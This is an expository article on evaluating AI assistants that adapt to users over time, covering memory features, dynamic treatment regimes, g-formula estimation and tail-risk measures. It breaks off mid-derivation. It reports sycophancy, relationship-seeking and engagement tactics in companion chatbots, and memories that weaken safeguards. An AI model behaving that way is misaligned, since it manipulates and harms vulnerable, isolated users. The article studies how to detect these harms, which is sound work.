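# Evaluating AI systems that adapt to each user over time

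## How AI systems adapt to individual users, and what ordinary tests miss

Chatbots and other AI assistants increasingly adapt to individual users. Two people can ask ChatGPT the same question and get different answers, because it keeps notes on each person's earlier conversations and uses them when it replies. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) defines this personalisation as an AI system adapting its behaviour to information it has, or can infer, about an individual user. Recommender systems and targeted advertising have done something similar for years, and researchers who study them worry that these systems shape what people want as well as responding to it.

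Evaluating an adaptive assistant means finding out what happens to people who use it for weeks or months. Most safety tests of language models (the text-generating programs behind chatbots) check only whether a given reply to a given prompt is acceptable. An assistant may pass every such test and raise its users' average wellbeing, yet still lead some of them step by step into harm. Medicine has long had a similar problem. Doctors change a treatment as the patient responds, so a trial has to evaluate the whole plan for changing it. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn which actions bring the best results over time, also has methods for evaluating a rule for choosing actions. Evaluators of adaptive assistants can borrow from both fields.

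### How a system adapts to one person

The most common method changes the prompt, the text a language model works from, and leaves the model itself unchanged. The prompt contains the user's message, instructions from the company that runs the assistant (the system prompt), and facts about the user added by a memory feature. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the typical approach in deployed products. In *MAPLE* (2026), a proposed design for such a system, the software searches its store for preferences relevant to the user's question, writes them into the prompt as a short list, and adds an instruction to adapt the reply to them. If the user asks a programming question, for example, the software includes her preference for code over prose but omits her preferred meeting times.

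How a system adapts to a user depends on the wording of its instructions as well as on its memories of that user. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes two sample system prompts. One tells the model to use a memory where it is clearly relevant and not to force in unrelated ones. The other tells it always to look for ways to connect the query to the user's life, and to omit a memory only if it is completely unrelated and including it would mislead. The same model with the same memories would behave differently under these two prompts, so testing it with one is weak evidence about how it behaves with the other.

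The notes can come from a questionnaire instead of conversation. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a five-day trial in which some participants talked to an assistant that received a summary of their earlier sessions, rewritten at the end of each day. For others, the assistant worked from an intake questionnaire, which took a median of 26 minutes to fill in. A language model turned the answers into a short persona in plain words, so that a score on the psychological scale "need for cognition" became "likes mental challenges". The persona stayed the same all week. A fixed persona makes an assistant treat people differently from one another, but only the growing summary lets it change how it treats the same person from one day to the next.

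Per-user preference models put the person into numbers instead of sentences. In ordinary training, people compare pairs of replies, and a reward model learns to predict which reply people prefer, as if everyone had the same taste. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) drops that assumption. It gives user $i$ a reward for reply $y$ to prompt $x$ of the form

$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_j \lambda^i_j \, r_j(x,y),$$

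where the functions $r_j$ are common to all users and the weights $\lambda^i_j$ belong to one. Because there are only a few weights to estimate, five answers from a new user were enough to beat a standard reward model. Kirk and colleagues used a related idea to train the model itself. Each of their users has a learned code, equivalent in length to ten word-pieces, which the software places ahead of the prompt; the code is a weighted mixture of components that all users share, and strangers get a generic one. A user can read a list of memories and object to an item on it. Nobody can do that with a string of learned numbers.

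Learning algorithms that update from feedback go further, because they change how the system replies as well as the notes it keeps. The system acts, receives some signal (a rating, a return visit, a longer session) and shifts towards whatever scored well. *Teaching Language Models to Evolve with Users* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to a model that infers a user's profile during a dialogue and revises it turn by turn. A second language model scores each reply for its fit with the inferred profile. The scores from five pass-or-fail checks, including relevance and engagement, are multiplied together, so failing any one reduces the reward to zero. The reward for replies doesn't measure how the user fares afterwards. The reinforcement learning happens before deployment. Commercial assistants also adapt more slowly, as chats from many users help train later versions of the model. A system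 trained on approval may learn to treat a susceptible minority of users differently from everyone else.

### What deployed assistants remember

The most detailed evidence on what a deployed AI system stores in its memory comes from ChatGPT. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) recruited 80 regular users, who obtained their chat histories under European data protection law and donated them. The histories held 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the 80 users. Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed an explicit request to remember something. ChatGPT created the other 96% without being asked. The study identified requests by searching for words such as "remember", "note that" and "save", so it may have counted some entries as unrequested because the request was oddly worded, but there would have to be a great many of these to change the overall result.

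About half of the entries (52%) had psychological content, meaning they described the user's desires, intentions, emotions, beliefs or other mental states. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled the entries, and it agreed with two human annotators an average of 93% of the time on a sample. Desires were the most common, appearing in 73% of the psychological entries, while emotions appeared in 14%. One entry recorded that a user had felt lonely at times, despite having friends and family, and wanted more companionship. Another recorded that a user who was short of money and lacked ready access to doctors relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice. More than a third of participants had health information in memory, although OpenAI's stated policy was not to store sensitive details proactively.

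The entries were mostly faithful to what people had typed. A language model acting as judge rated 77% of them as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. When one user asked for bands like Nirvana, the system added an entry saying that the user likes Nirvana. If that inference was wrong, the error is harmless, but an equally casual inference about someone's loneliness might do harm.

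These figures describe an older design, which stored memories as a list of separate items. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced a redesign in 2026, describes a background process that now works through many past conversations and writes a synthesis, which it keeps revising. For example, an entry about a coming trip to Singapore becomes an entry about a past one. Presumably the system itself now creates an even larger share of what ChatGPT remembers. OpenAI's help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, lists past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources, depending on plan and region. Users can read and correct a summary, but it is incomplete by design, so someone who audits ChatGPT by reading it sees only part of what the next reply depends on. The button "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to a fact less often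 but doesn't delete the fact's source.

Anthropic's assistant, Claude, saves individual topics during a conversation. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes memory as on by default for personal plans and off by default for organisations. Users can view, edit or delete every stored topic. Claude does not store health, religion, politics and similar subjects unless the user opts in. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of opting in so that a gluten allergy affects recipe suggestions. The default protects privacy, but it also means that if someone tells Claude about their depression in March, Claude may have no stored note of it in April. It is unclear whether that makes the April replies safer or riskier.

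Google's Gemini also learns from past chats by default, as Google stated when it extended the setting to Canada. With the user's permission, it can also draw on Gmail, Photos and Search history. Google's *Make the switch* explains how users can bring memories over from a rival assistant by asking it for a summary of their preferences and pasting that into Gemini. An evaluator can therefore encounter a user who is new to a system that already has a lot of information about them, none of it from its own conversations. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Google had begun to let US subscribers see, edit and delete Gemini's stored memories.

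### Policies, trajectories and outcomes

A *policy* is the rule by which a system chooses its next action from what it knows so far. In an assistant, the model, system prompt, memory-selection software and settings together make up the policy. The notation $\pi(a \mid h)$ means the probability that the system takes action $a$ given the history $h$. An assistant with a frozen model and a growing memory follows a single policy, but it may treat a person differently in June than in January because $h$ has changed. In a system that learns from feedback, $\pi$ itself changes, so an evaluation from January may no longer describe the system's policy in June.

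A *trajectory* is one user's whole sequence of states, system actions and outcomes. The order matters because each part affects the next. A reply affects the user's mood or habits, the user then writes something different, the software stores a note about it, and the note affects later replies. The policy therefore helps produce its own later inputs. A *static benchmark*, by contrast, is a fixed set of prompts scored reply by reply, with no user who changes in response.

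In statistics, a *potential outcome* is the result a person would have under a given course of action, whether or not that course is the one taken. If $Y_i(a)$ is the wellbeing of user $i$ after course $a$, then the effect on that user of choosing $a$ over $b$ is $Y_i(a) - Y_i(b)$. Nobody can observe this difference, because each person lives through only one of the two courses. The *average effect* is the mean of this difference over a population, $E[Y(a) - Y(b)]$. A randomised trial can estimate it, because random assignment makes the two groups alike apart from the treatment. But the average effect can be positive even when the effect on some people is large and negative.

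### What tests of single replies leave out

Static benchmarks can partly account for memory. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 language models prompts with stored memories. The median failure rate was 53% on prompts that tested whether a model would bring up facts from an unrelated part of the user's life, and 97% on prompts that tested for sycophancy, here meaning the use of a memory to reinforce the user's existing biases. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found that harmless memories also weaken models' safeguards by making them more likely to interpret a harmful request as innocent.

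These are real defects, and a benchmark can find them with little effort. But the benchmark uses a memory list prepared in advance in place of the user's past, and the reply goes to a scorer instead of a person. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* posed each harmful query on its own, for efficiency. A test like this can show that a model mishandles a note about loneliness, but not whether the user will be lonelier in a month.

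The scorer also needs to know who the user is. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) collected health and finance advice from three leading models and had another language model rate its safety from 1 to 7, once without any information about the user and once with a profile. Professionals in the two fields wrote the profiles, which described users with low, medium or high vulnerability. Without a profile, the advice scored about 5, "safe". With one, the same advice scored about 3, "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable users and 5 or 6 for users with low vulnerability. The study did not check the rating model against human raters, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but its direction was the same for all three models in both fields. The paper concludes that scoring without context amounts to scoring for an implicit average user. Including details in the prompt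 that people said they would disclose did not close the gap.

It is harder to represent the passage of time in a prompt than to include a user's profile. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, give the example of a user who mentions signs of depression ten times. Ten mentions in one conversation may reflect curiosity about the subject, while one a week for ten weeks may point to a worsening condition. The amount of text is about the same, but a test that scores each session separately would record only one passing mention each week.

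Companies do test memory over longer spans, but for other purposes. OpenAI's *Dreaming* announcement reports progress on carrying useful facts forward, following the user's preferences, and keeping information current. These aims all concern how well ChatGPT uses what it has stored, and a system could do very well on them while its users did badly. User ratings may not solve this problem. In a blind comparison by Kirk and colleagues, 530 people from 52 countries preferred models trained on human preferences to both a generic model and one that used personal details in the prompt. The preferred models were also more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. Participants rewarded those traits in conversations that lasted minutes, but Kirk and colleagues suspect the traits do damage over longer periods.

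### A companion assistant with two decisions

Adaptation to individual users matters most clearly in companion apps, which offer conversation and company more than help with tasks. Some of these apps adapt directly to use. Common Sense Media (2026), a US non-profit that rates technology for families, assessed xAI's chatbot Grok and found companion characters with relationship levels and "streaks" that unlock special clothing. It also found that even the companions for teenagers became less safe with prolonged use.

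A simplified companion assistant, with invented numbers throughout, illustrates the difficulty. One user in ten is isolated, with few other people to talk to. The assistant makes two decisions about each user. On the first day, it opens either warmly or neutrally. At week four, it checks whether the person's use has risen, which happens for half of users, whether or not they are isolated and whichever opening they received. If use has risen, the assistant either deepens the relationship, with more personal questions and more talk of closeness, or holds back. If use has not risen, the assistant holds back and the user's wellbeing does not change, so they score 0.

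Medical statisticians call each way of making both decisions a *dynamic treatment regime*, or regime for short. A regime is a sequence of decision rules, one for each point where the system could have acted differently. The table gives the change in wellbeing, in points, under the four regimes.

| Regime | Isolated users whose use rose | Other users whose use rose | Mean where use rose | Mean over all users |
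|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral opening, hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Warm opening, hold back | +1 | +0.5 | 0.55 | 0.275 |
| Neutral opening, deepen | +1 | +0.5 | 0.55 | 0.275 |
| Warm opening, deepen | −5 | +1.5 | 0.85 | 0.425 |

In the last row, the mean among users whose use rose is 0.1 × (−5) + 0.9 × 1.5 = 0.85. These users are half of the total and the other half score 0, so the mean over everyone is 0.425. By this average, a warm opening followed by deepening is clearly the best of the four. Out of 100,000 users, 50,000 stay where they were and 45,000 gain 1.5 points each. The other 5,000, or one user in twenty, are the isolated people whose use rose, and they lose 5 points each.

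Suppose two teams at the company each test one of the two features. One team tests the warm opening while the system still holds back in week four. It finds an average gain of 0.275, and if it analyses isolated users separately, it finds that they gain the most. The other team tests deepening after a neutral opening and gets the same result. Both features look safe for average and vulnerable users, and the company adds both to the product.

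Even a trial of the finished product might not reveal the harm. Adding the separate gains predicts an average gain of 0.55 points, and the trial would find 0.425, which looks like ordinary diminishing returns. But this average combines opposite results among people whose use rose. Most of them gain more than the sum predicts (1.5 points instead of 1), while the isolated ones lose 5 points instead of gaining 2.

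Reading the messages would not help much. The deepening message that comes before a loss of 5 points can be identical to the one that brings an isolated user a gain of 1 after a neutral opening, so a static benchmark that scores the message by itself must score it the same in both cases. The harm is also hard to recognise in the person. An isolated user whose use rises has four potential outcomes (0, +1, +1 and −5) but experiences only one. If that outcome is −5, the company's records show a lonely person who used the app more and more and felt worse, but some lonely people get worse without any app. To tell whether the app caused the decline, an evaluator needs to compare the user with similar people who went through a different regime.

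## Describing the system as a treatment regime

Comparing people who went through different regimes requires an exact description of each regime. The statistical methods for this grew out of research on industrial workers. James Robins, an American doctor, used to testify in workers' compensation cases, where he was regularly asked whether a workplace chemical had probably caused a death. Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014) recount in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* that most biostatisticians at the time accepted only randomised trials as evidence of causation, but a trial that exposed workers to a harmful chemical would have been unethical.

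Robins (1986), in *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies*, addressed a problem in studying exposure that lasts for years. Disabled workers tend to leave their jobs, which ends their exposure, so the workers with the most exposure are often the ones who stayed healthy enough to keep working. Standard analyses that ignore employment status can underestimate the harm because they compare less exposed, sicker people with more exposed, healthier ones. Adjusting for employment status can also lead to an underestimate, because earlier exposure may be why someone stopped working, and the adjustment then removes part of the harm being measured. When Robins reanalysed the deaths of copper smelter workers exposed to arsenic, he found an increase in deaths, including from lung cancer, that standard methods had missed.

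An assistant could produce the same pattern. If people it upsets tend to stop using it, the heaviest users after a year may look well even if it has harmed many others.

*Optimal dynamic treatment regimes* (Murphy, 2003) described a treatment that changes with the patient as a list of decision rules, and showed how to estimate the best list from data. The motivating example was Fast Track, a programme for young children at risk of conduct disorders. Each semester a counsellor scored how well the family was functioning. Families that scored 8 or less got 16 home visits in the next semester, those that scored 9 to 16 got 8 visits, and the rest got 4. The team did not give every family the maximum, partly because it feared that too many visits would make families dependent. A companion app that becomes warmer as people use it more follows the same kind of rule, but it gives the most warmth to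 its heaviest users rather than to those in greatest need.

### Notation

Number the decision points $k = 1, \dots, K$. The history $H_k$ is everything known about the user just before decision $k$, including the system's own earlier actions. The action is $A_k$, and the rule $d_k$ turns the history into an action, $A_k = d_k(H_k)$. The regime is the whole sequence, $d = (d_1, \dots, d_K)$. The outcome $Y$ comes after the last decision, and larger values are better. $Y(d)$ is the potential outcome for a user whom the system treats by regime $d$ throughout, and the *value* of the regime is

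$$V(d) = E[Y(d)],$$

the mean outcome if everyone in the population were treated by $d$.

In the companion example, $H_1$ records whether the user is isolated and $A_1$ is the warm or neutral opening. $H_2$ adds the opening and whether the person's use has risen by week four. The rule $d_2$ might be "deepen if use has risen, otherwise hold back". Whether use has risen is then a *tailoring variable*, a fact about the user's history that the next action depends on.

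Assistants usually choose their words partly at random, so the same history can lead to different replies. A treatment regime can represent this if each rule assigns a probability to every action instead of selecting one, as in Lizotte and Tahmasebi (2018), *On Prediction and Tolerance Intervals for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*. Such a regime is a policy restricted to the decisions under study.

### Estimating a value from data

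Each user goes through only one sequence of actions, so an evaluator needs assumptions to get from the data to $V(d)$. Wang and Tom (2025) list the standard ones in *A tutorial on optimal dynamic treatment regimes*:

- Consistency: the outcome we observe is the potential outcome under the actions the system took. In symbols, $Y = Y(a_1, \dots, a_K)$ if $A_1 = a_1, \dots, A_K = a_K$, and likewise for anything measured along the way.
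- Sequential ignorability: among users with the same recorded history, the system's choice of action is unrelated to how they would fare under each action. In symbols, $A_k$ is independent of the potential outcomes given $H_k$.
- Positivity, or support: every action the regime would take had some chance of occurring in the data, $P(A_k = d_k(H_k) \mid H_k) > 0$ for every history that can arise under the regime.
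- No interference: one user's outcomes do not depend on how the system treats other users.

With two decisions, these assumptions lead to a formula in a few steps. Take users with the same starting history, let $a_1$ be the opening that the regime gives them, and let $L$ record whether their use has risen. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
E[Y(d)] &= E[Y(d) \mid A_1 = a_1] \\
&= \sum_l P(L = l \mid A_1 = a_1)\, E[Y(d) \mid A_1 = a_1, L = l] \\
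&= \sum_l P(L = l \mid A_1 = a_1)\, E[Y(d) \mid A_1 = a_1, L = l, A_2 = d_2(l)] \\
&= \sum_l P(L = l \mid A_1 = a_1)\, E[Y \mid A_1 = a_1, L = l, A_2 = d_2(l)].
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line uses ignorability at the first decision. The second splits the average by whether use rose. The third uses ignorability at the second decision, and the fourth uses consistency to replace a potential outcome with an observed one. Positivity ensures that the data contain people to average over. The last line is Robins's *g-formula*, and an evaluator can estimate every term in it. If users have different starting histories, the evaluator applies the formula to each group of users with the same history and averages the results, weighted by group size.

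For a warm opening followed by deepening, the formula gives isolated users 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 0 = −2.5 points, and other users 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. The regime's value is 0.1 × (−2.5) + 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.425, as in the table of regimes.

Now suppose the data come from an earlier version of the app. After a warm opening and a rise in use, it deepened the relationship with 80% of isolated users but only 20% of the others, perhaps because its memory held notes about loneliness. Isolated users then make up 31% of the group that got deepening, and that group's average outcome is −0.5. An evaluator who cannot tell who was isolated would estimate the regime's value at −0.25. If the two percentages were swapped, the estimate would be +0.66. The true value is 0.425 in both cases, so the evaluator could not tell even whether the estimate was too high or too low.

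The g-formula also solves the problem of the smelter workers. In the companion example, the opening has no effect on use. Suppose instead that a warm opening raised use among 70% of people rather than 50%. The formula would then weight the outcomes by the new percentages and give 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595. An analysis that compared only people with the same level of use would miss the part of the opening's effect that comes through use. For regimes that choose actions at random, the evaluator also averages over the actions, weighting each by its probability. *On the multiply robust estimation of the mean of the g-functional* (2017) gives the conditions, which include support for every action the regime might take.

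Schulte, Tsiatis and colleagues (2014), in *Q- and A-Learning Methods for Estimating Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, note that randomising at every decision point guarantees sequential ignorability, but that nobody can verify it from observational data alone. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, doubt that it holds for messages within a chat. People's changing beliefs and engagement affect both the later messages and the outcome, but may not appear in the transcript.

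This objection is strong against outside researchers who have transcripts but no access to the memory store, but weaker against the company. Murphy points out that the assumption also holds in computer experiments where each decision depends only on past information. If a company logs everything that went into a reply (prompt, retrieved memories, settings), a hidden trait can influence the reply only through something in the log.

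Positivity then becomes the harder condition to meet. As Fresh and Shin also observe, a long conversation may be effectively unique, so there is no comparable user who got a different reply. Shortening the history makes users comparable again, but ignorability fails if the evaluator drops a fact that influenced the system, such as the user's isolation. Randomising the action at a few chosen decision points avoids this dilemma.

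### Choices the evaluator has to make

A decision point can be a fixed time, such as week four, or an event, such as each reply, the start of each session, or any mention of distress by the user. Adding decision points quickly makes the analysis unmanageable, because with two actions and two user states at each point, ten points allow more than a million different histories. The system's earlier behaviour may also affect whether an event happens. For example, users may report more distress to a warm assistant because they are more willing to confide in it. Comparing outcomes for all users is therefore safer than comparing them only for those who reported distress.

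The evaluator also has to reduce free text to a few actions. In an example from *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018), the many ways of saying that a political candidate served in the military all count as the same treatment. But an experimenter can randomise only the texts, not the underlying feature, so estimating the effect of military service requires an extra assumption. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) makes the related point that assigning a label to a text may also change its other attributes. For example, a message that deepens a relationship may also be longer or more flattering than one that holds back.

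Such differences threaten consistency because "deepen" no longer means one thing. *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption* (2025) discusses these hidden versions of a treatment and mentions redefining the treatment as a theoretical remedy. This is often practical for assistants, because the evaluator can define the action as an instruction the company controls, such as a system prompt line telling the model to ask more personal questions. A trial then estimates the effect of adding that line, which is the change the company is deciding whether to make. It doesn't show which feature of the messages caused the effect.

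Another approach, in *Policy Learning with a Natural Language Action Space* (Zhang, Wang and Dhillon, 2025), is to represent each message as a set of numbers instead of assigning it to a crude category, and to search for the wording with the best predicted outcome. The paper's mental health test used messages that ChatGPT had written to be either effective or ineffective, so it is weak evidence that the method could find what helps real people.

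*A Graphical Approach to State Variable Selection in Off-policy Learning* (2025) notes that statisticians who study treatment regimes often keep the full history. This is rarely feasible with chat logs. A reasonable minimum is the information the system used to choose its action, plus any facts needed to identify users at risk.

The length of follow-up is part of the definition of $Y$. A study of the companion app that ended in week three would never observe deepening. The evaluator should start follow-up when the regimes first differ, continue well past the last decision under study, and report the value with its date ("at 12 weeks"), since an early gain may reverse. People who quit the app must still be counted. Wang and Tom assume for simplicity that nobody drops out, but users of an assistant may leave because of how it treated them.

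Finally, the evaluator has to decide whether the system being tested includes memory and learning. The notes in a user's memory store are part of the history, since they come from earlier conversations, while the software that writes, revises and retrieves them is part of the regime.

Fresh and Shin count conversational memory among the threats to a stable policy. Memory confined to one user does not seem to pose this threat, provided that the regime includes the memory software. Learning across users is a more serious problem. If the system learns from one user that an argument works and then tries it on the next, the second user's outcome depends on the first user's treatment, which is called interference. The evaluator then has to test the learning algorithm on whole groups of users, with a separate copy for each group. If the company replaces the model halfway through a study, the periods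 before and after belong to different regimes.

### What to compare the system with

The value of a regime means little without another regime to compare it with. The obvious comparison is the same assistant with no memory between sessions. The difference in value between the two is the total effect of memory, which combines the convenience of not repeating oneself, the feeling of being known, and changes in how the system treats the person.

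A second option is to freeze the memory at a chosen date. Both groups have the same experience until then, so any later difference comes from continued updating. This is the most direct test of whether an assistant gradually leads people in a particular direction. But frozen notes go out of date. A frozen assistant that keeps asking about a job the user has lost may do badly for reasons unrelated to the safety of updating.

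The third option gives each user the adaptation that the system developed for someone else. Psychologists call a similar design a yoked control. It keeps the amount of personalisation about the same but removes the fit between the system and the person. Together with the no-memory version, it splits the total effect in two:

$$V(\text{own}) - V(\text{none}) = [V(\text{own}) - V(\text{other})] + [V(\text{other}) - V(\text{none})].$$

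The first bracket is the effect of fit, and the second is the effect of personalised treatment that does not fit. The right remedy depends on which effect is responsible. If isolated users do badly only when the adaptation is their own, the system may have found what works on them in particular. If they do just as badly with an adaptation made for someone else, the cause may be general warmth or familiarity, in which case limiting what the system remembers would not help much.

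Copying another user's memories would be a privacy breach, and users would notice if the assistant asked about a dog they don't have. The evaluator can instead copy the style and timing of the adaptation, for example by having the system deepen the relationship on the same date as it did with the other user.

### An audit of companion response policies

*When Chatbots Accommodate*, by Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), is the most detailed attempt so far to describe the policies of companion chatbots from real conversations. They analysed about 47,000 turns (single messages by a user or a chatbot) from two earlier studies. In one study, users donated their conversations with the companion services Replika and Character.AI, and 145 of these conversations were suitable. In the other, 110 participants talked weekly for four weeks to a chatbot with persistent memory. This chatbot ran on GPT-4.1,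 an OpenAI model from 2025, with minimal instructions.

Under the coding scheme, Gemini 3 Flash labelled each user message with one of five states: distress with an external cause, internal distress, seeking help, expressing a significant belief, and not vulnerable. It labelled each chatbot message with one of seven response types: setting a boundary, pushing back or referring the user elsewhere (a single type); expressing care; giving advice; asking a follow-up question; validating feelings; agreeing with a belief; and other. Two of the researchers checked 300 exchanges by hand. They agreed with each other at 0.66 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and Gemini's agreement was 0.70 with one and 0.59 with the other. On average, the labels are therefore about as reliable as a human coder's, but they are much less reliable for some response types.

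Chu and colleagues then used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would best explain observed behaviour. They assigned a reward to each of the 35 pairs of user state and response type, taking into account how each response changes the chances of the user's next state. A response with a higher total expected reward, now and later, gets a higher probability. This gives a table of $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of response $a$ when the user is in state $s$. On conversations held back for testing, the table predicted responses about as well as smoothed counts did, with an advantage mainly where data were scarce. It can be read as a tidied-up record of how often each response followed each state, but it does not reveal what the company trained the model to do.

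When users expressed internal distress, GPT-4.1's probability of giving advice was 25 percentage points higher than Character.AI's and 30 points higher than Replika's. Replika mostly asked follow-up questions, and Character.AI had no dominant type of response. These differences reflect the datasets as much as the products, because the studies recruited different people and the Character.AI chats involved 112 different characters.

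The four-week change in GPT-4.1 is more relevant to adaptation. The probability of a follow-up question fell by 6.5 points a week after external distress and by 8.3 points a week after internal distress. The probability of a boundary, pushback or referral after internal distress rose by 3.7 points a week. The mix of user states stayed about the same, so a change in what people brought to the chat does not explain the trend, at least at this level of detail. A simpler analysis of the raw frequencies confirmed the fall in questions after external distress. For internal distress, it found a smaller fall that was not statistically significant.

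The systems' responses also varied between users. GPT-4.1 asked fewer questions of people with high scores for depression, anxiety and loneliness when they described external distress. Replika asked these people more questions when they described internal distress. Chu and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory because some groups were small.

The coarse categories discard a lot of information. The state is only the user's latest message, so the table cannot distinguish a chatbot's fifth question in a row from its first. This missing history matters, because a model that was also given the chatbot's previous response predicted the next one 5 to 18 percentage points more accurately. The labelling instructions also required Gemini to count agreement with a user's complaint about a partner as validation, and to reserve "agreement" for broad beliefs about the world. The low rate of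 belief agreement (1.9% of responses) is therefore weak evidence against sycophancy.

Pushback is a bigger problem because Gemini found only 29% to 34% of the replies that the human coders classed as boundaries, pushback or referrals, though it was usually right when it used the label. If the hand-checked sample is representative, the true share of such replies is about 6%, not the measured 2.1%. The upward trend is probably real even though Gemini missed many of these replies. When Claude Opus 4.8 relabelled the GPT-4.1 conversations, it found an increase from 2.9% to 6.0% over the four weeks, compared with 1.0% to 2.5% in Gemini's labels.

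The claim about what increased is much weaker. Chu and colleagues report that boundary-setting made up 55% of the rise, referrals 37% and real pushback only 8%, and conclude that the chatbot was handing users off instead of challenging them. But this breakdown covers only replies that Gemini put in the category. Gemini was told to include every referral to outside help but often labeled corrective replies as validation, so the replies it missed may well contain more pushback than those it found. The first week had only 21 replies in the category, and comparing early with late weeks instead raises pushback's share to 23%. The breakdown also combines replies to all kinds of user message, so it can't show what changed in replies to internal distress.

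The labels behind the fall in questions are better, since Gemini found about 80% of the questions. Chu and colleagues regard the fall as a sign of disengagement, because earlier research links follow-up questions to less rumination. They may be right, but an estimated policy gives only the probabilities of actions, and the g-formula also requires the outcomes that follow. In the companion example, deepening partly means asking more personal questions, so asking fewer would protect isolated users after a warm opening but deprive them of a benefit after a neutral one. The participants filled in depression, anxiety and loneliness scales, but the audit uses the scores only to group them, so it cannot show whether anyone became better or worse off.

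## Choosing measures of harm that averages cannot hide

In the companion example, the regime with the highest value was a warm opening followed by deepening, but one user in twenty lost 5 points under it. The table adds three measures that show this loss.

| Regime | Mean, all users | Mean, isolated users | Mean, worst-off 5% | Users worse off than under the first regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral opening, hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
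| Warm opening, hold back | 0.275 | 0.5 | 0 | 0% |
| Neutral opening, deepen | 0.275 | 0.5 | 0 | 0% |
| Warm opening, deepen | 0.425 | −2.5 | −5 | 5% |

### Subgroup means and tail risk

The simplest alternative to the overall mean is the mean within a group $g$, $E[Y(d) \mid G = g]$. The evaluator needs outcomes and group membership recorded before the regimes diverge. Grouping people by something the assistant may have changed, such as their use of it in month three, would put different kinds of people in the group under each regime.

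A subgroup mean reveals harm only if the analyst chose the right subgroup. Kallus (2022) points out in *Treatment Effect Risk* that it may be unclear which traits matter and whether the analyst has left out an important one. If isolation is equally common at all ages, splitting the companion app's users by age will not reveal the harm to isolated users. Measuring isolation poorly also dilutes the result. A screening question that catches half of the isolated users and wrongly flags a tenth of the others would give a mean of −0.41 in the flagged group instead of −2.5. Even the correct mean of −2.5 combines people who lost 5 points with an equal number who lost nothing.

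*Tail risk* needs no groups. It is the mean outcome among a stated worst-off fraction $\alpha$ of users, and people in finance call it conditional value at risk (CVaR). Kallus gives the formula

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Y) = \max_\beta \left\{ \beta + \frac{1}{\alpha} E[\min(Y - \beta,\, 0)] \right\}.$$

The best $\beta$ is the score that cuts off the worst-off fraction of users. The second term subtracts that group's average shortfall below $\beta$. For a warm opening followed by deepening, tail risk at 5% is −5, because the worst-off 5% all lost 5 points. For a neutral opening followed by holding back, it is 0. When users tie at the cutoff, the formula counts only enough of them to fill the fraction. In the warm-opening regime at 10%, the worst-off group includes the 5% who lost 5 points and an equal number of the many users who scored 0, so tail risk is −2.5. At 20% it is −1.25, and at 100%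 it is the mean, 0.425. An evaluator who can choose $\alpha$ after seeing the results can therefore make the same regime look dangerous or fairly mild.

Measuring tail risk requires only outcome scores from a representative sample under each regime, but the sample has to be large. With 1,000 users per regime, the estimate for the worst-off 5% is based on only 50 people. If the users who are doing worst stop answering surveys, the measured tail will look better than the real one.

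Lizotte and Tahmasebi propose tolerance intervals as another way to describe the spread of individual outcomes. With such an interval, an evaluator could say with 95% confidence that at least 90% of users will score between two given values under a regime. They warn that Q-learning, a common method for finding the best regime, cannot provide these intervals on its own. It works backwards from the last decision and replaces each person's actual outcome with a predicted mean, which discards much of the variation. A tolerance interval does not show how badly off the people outside it are, so tail risk is more useful for measuring harm.

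Neither measure shows whether a regime made particular people worse off, since the worst-off 5% may be different people under each regime. Kallus gives an example in which wellbeing follows the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1, under both regimes. If everyone keeps the same place on the curve, switching regimes changes nobody's wellbeing. If people's places under the two regimes are unrelated, the worst-affected tenth lose about 2.5 points on average, and if the order reverses completely, they lose 3.5. A trial would produce the same data in all three cases.

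The evaluator can still put a limit on the answer. Let $\delta$ be the effect on an individual of switching regimes, and $\tau(X)$ the average effect on people with recorded characteristics $X$. Kallus proves that

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\delta) \le \text{CVaR}_\alpha(\tau(X)).$$

Choosing the worst-affected people individually always shows at least as much harm as choosing them by their characteristics. In the companion example, an evaluator who knows which people are isolated can conclude that the worst-affected 5% lose at least 2.5 points on average, but they actually lose 5.

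### The fraction of users made worse off

People asking whether an assistant is safe often want to know how many users it harms. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, calls this the fraction negatively affected, which is the share of people whose outcome is worse under the new regime than it would have been under the old one, $P(Y(\text{new}) < Y(\text{old}))$. No trial can measure it directly, however large or well run, because nobody goes through both regimes.

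Take a bad outcome that either happens or doesn't, such as a spell of severe loneliness during the year. Its rate is $p_0$ under the old regime and $p_1$ under the new one. Let $h$ be the share of users who would become severely lonely only under the new regime, $b$ the share who would do so only under the old one, and $c$ the share who would do so under both. Then

$$p_1 = h + c, \qquad p_0 = b + c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad h = p_1 - p_0 + b.$$

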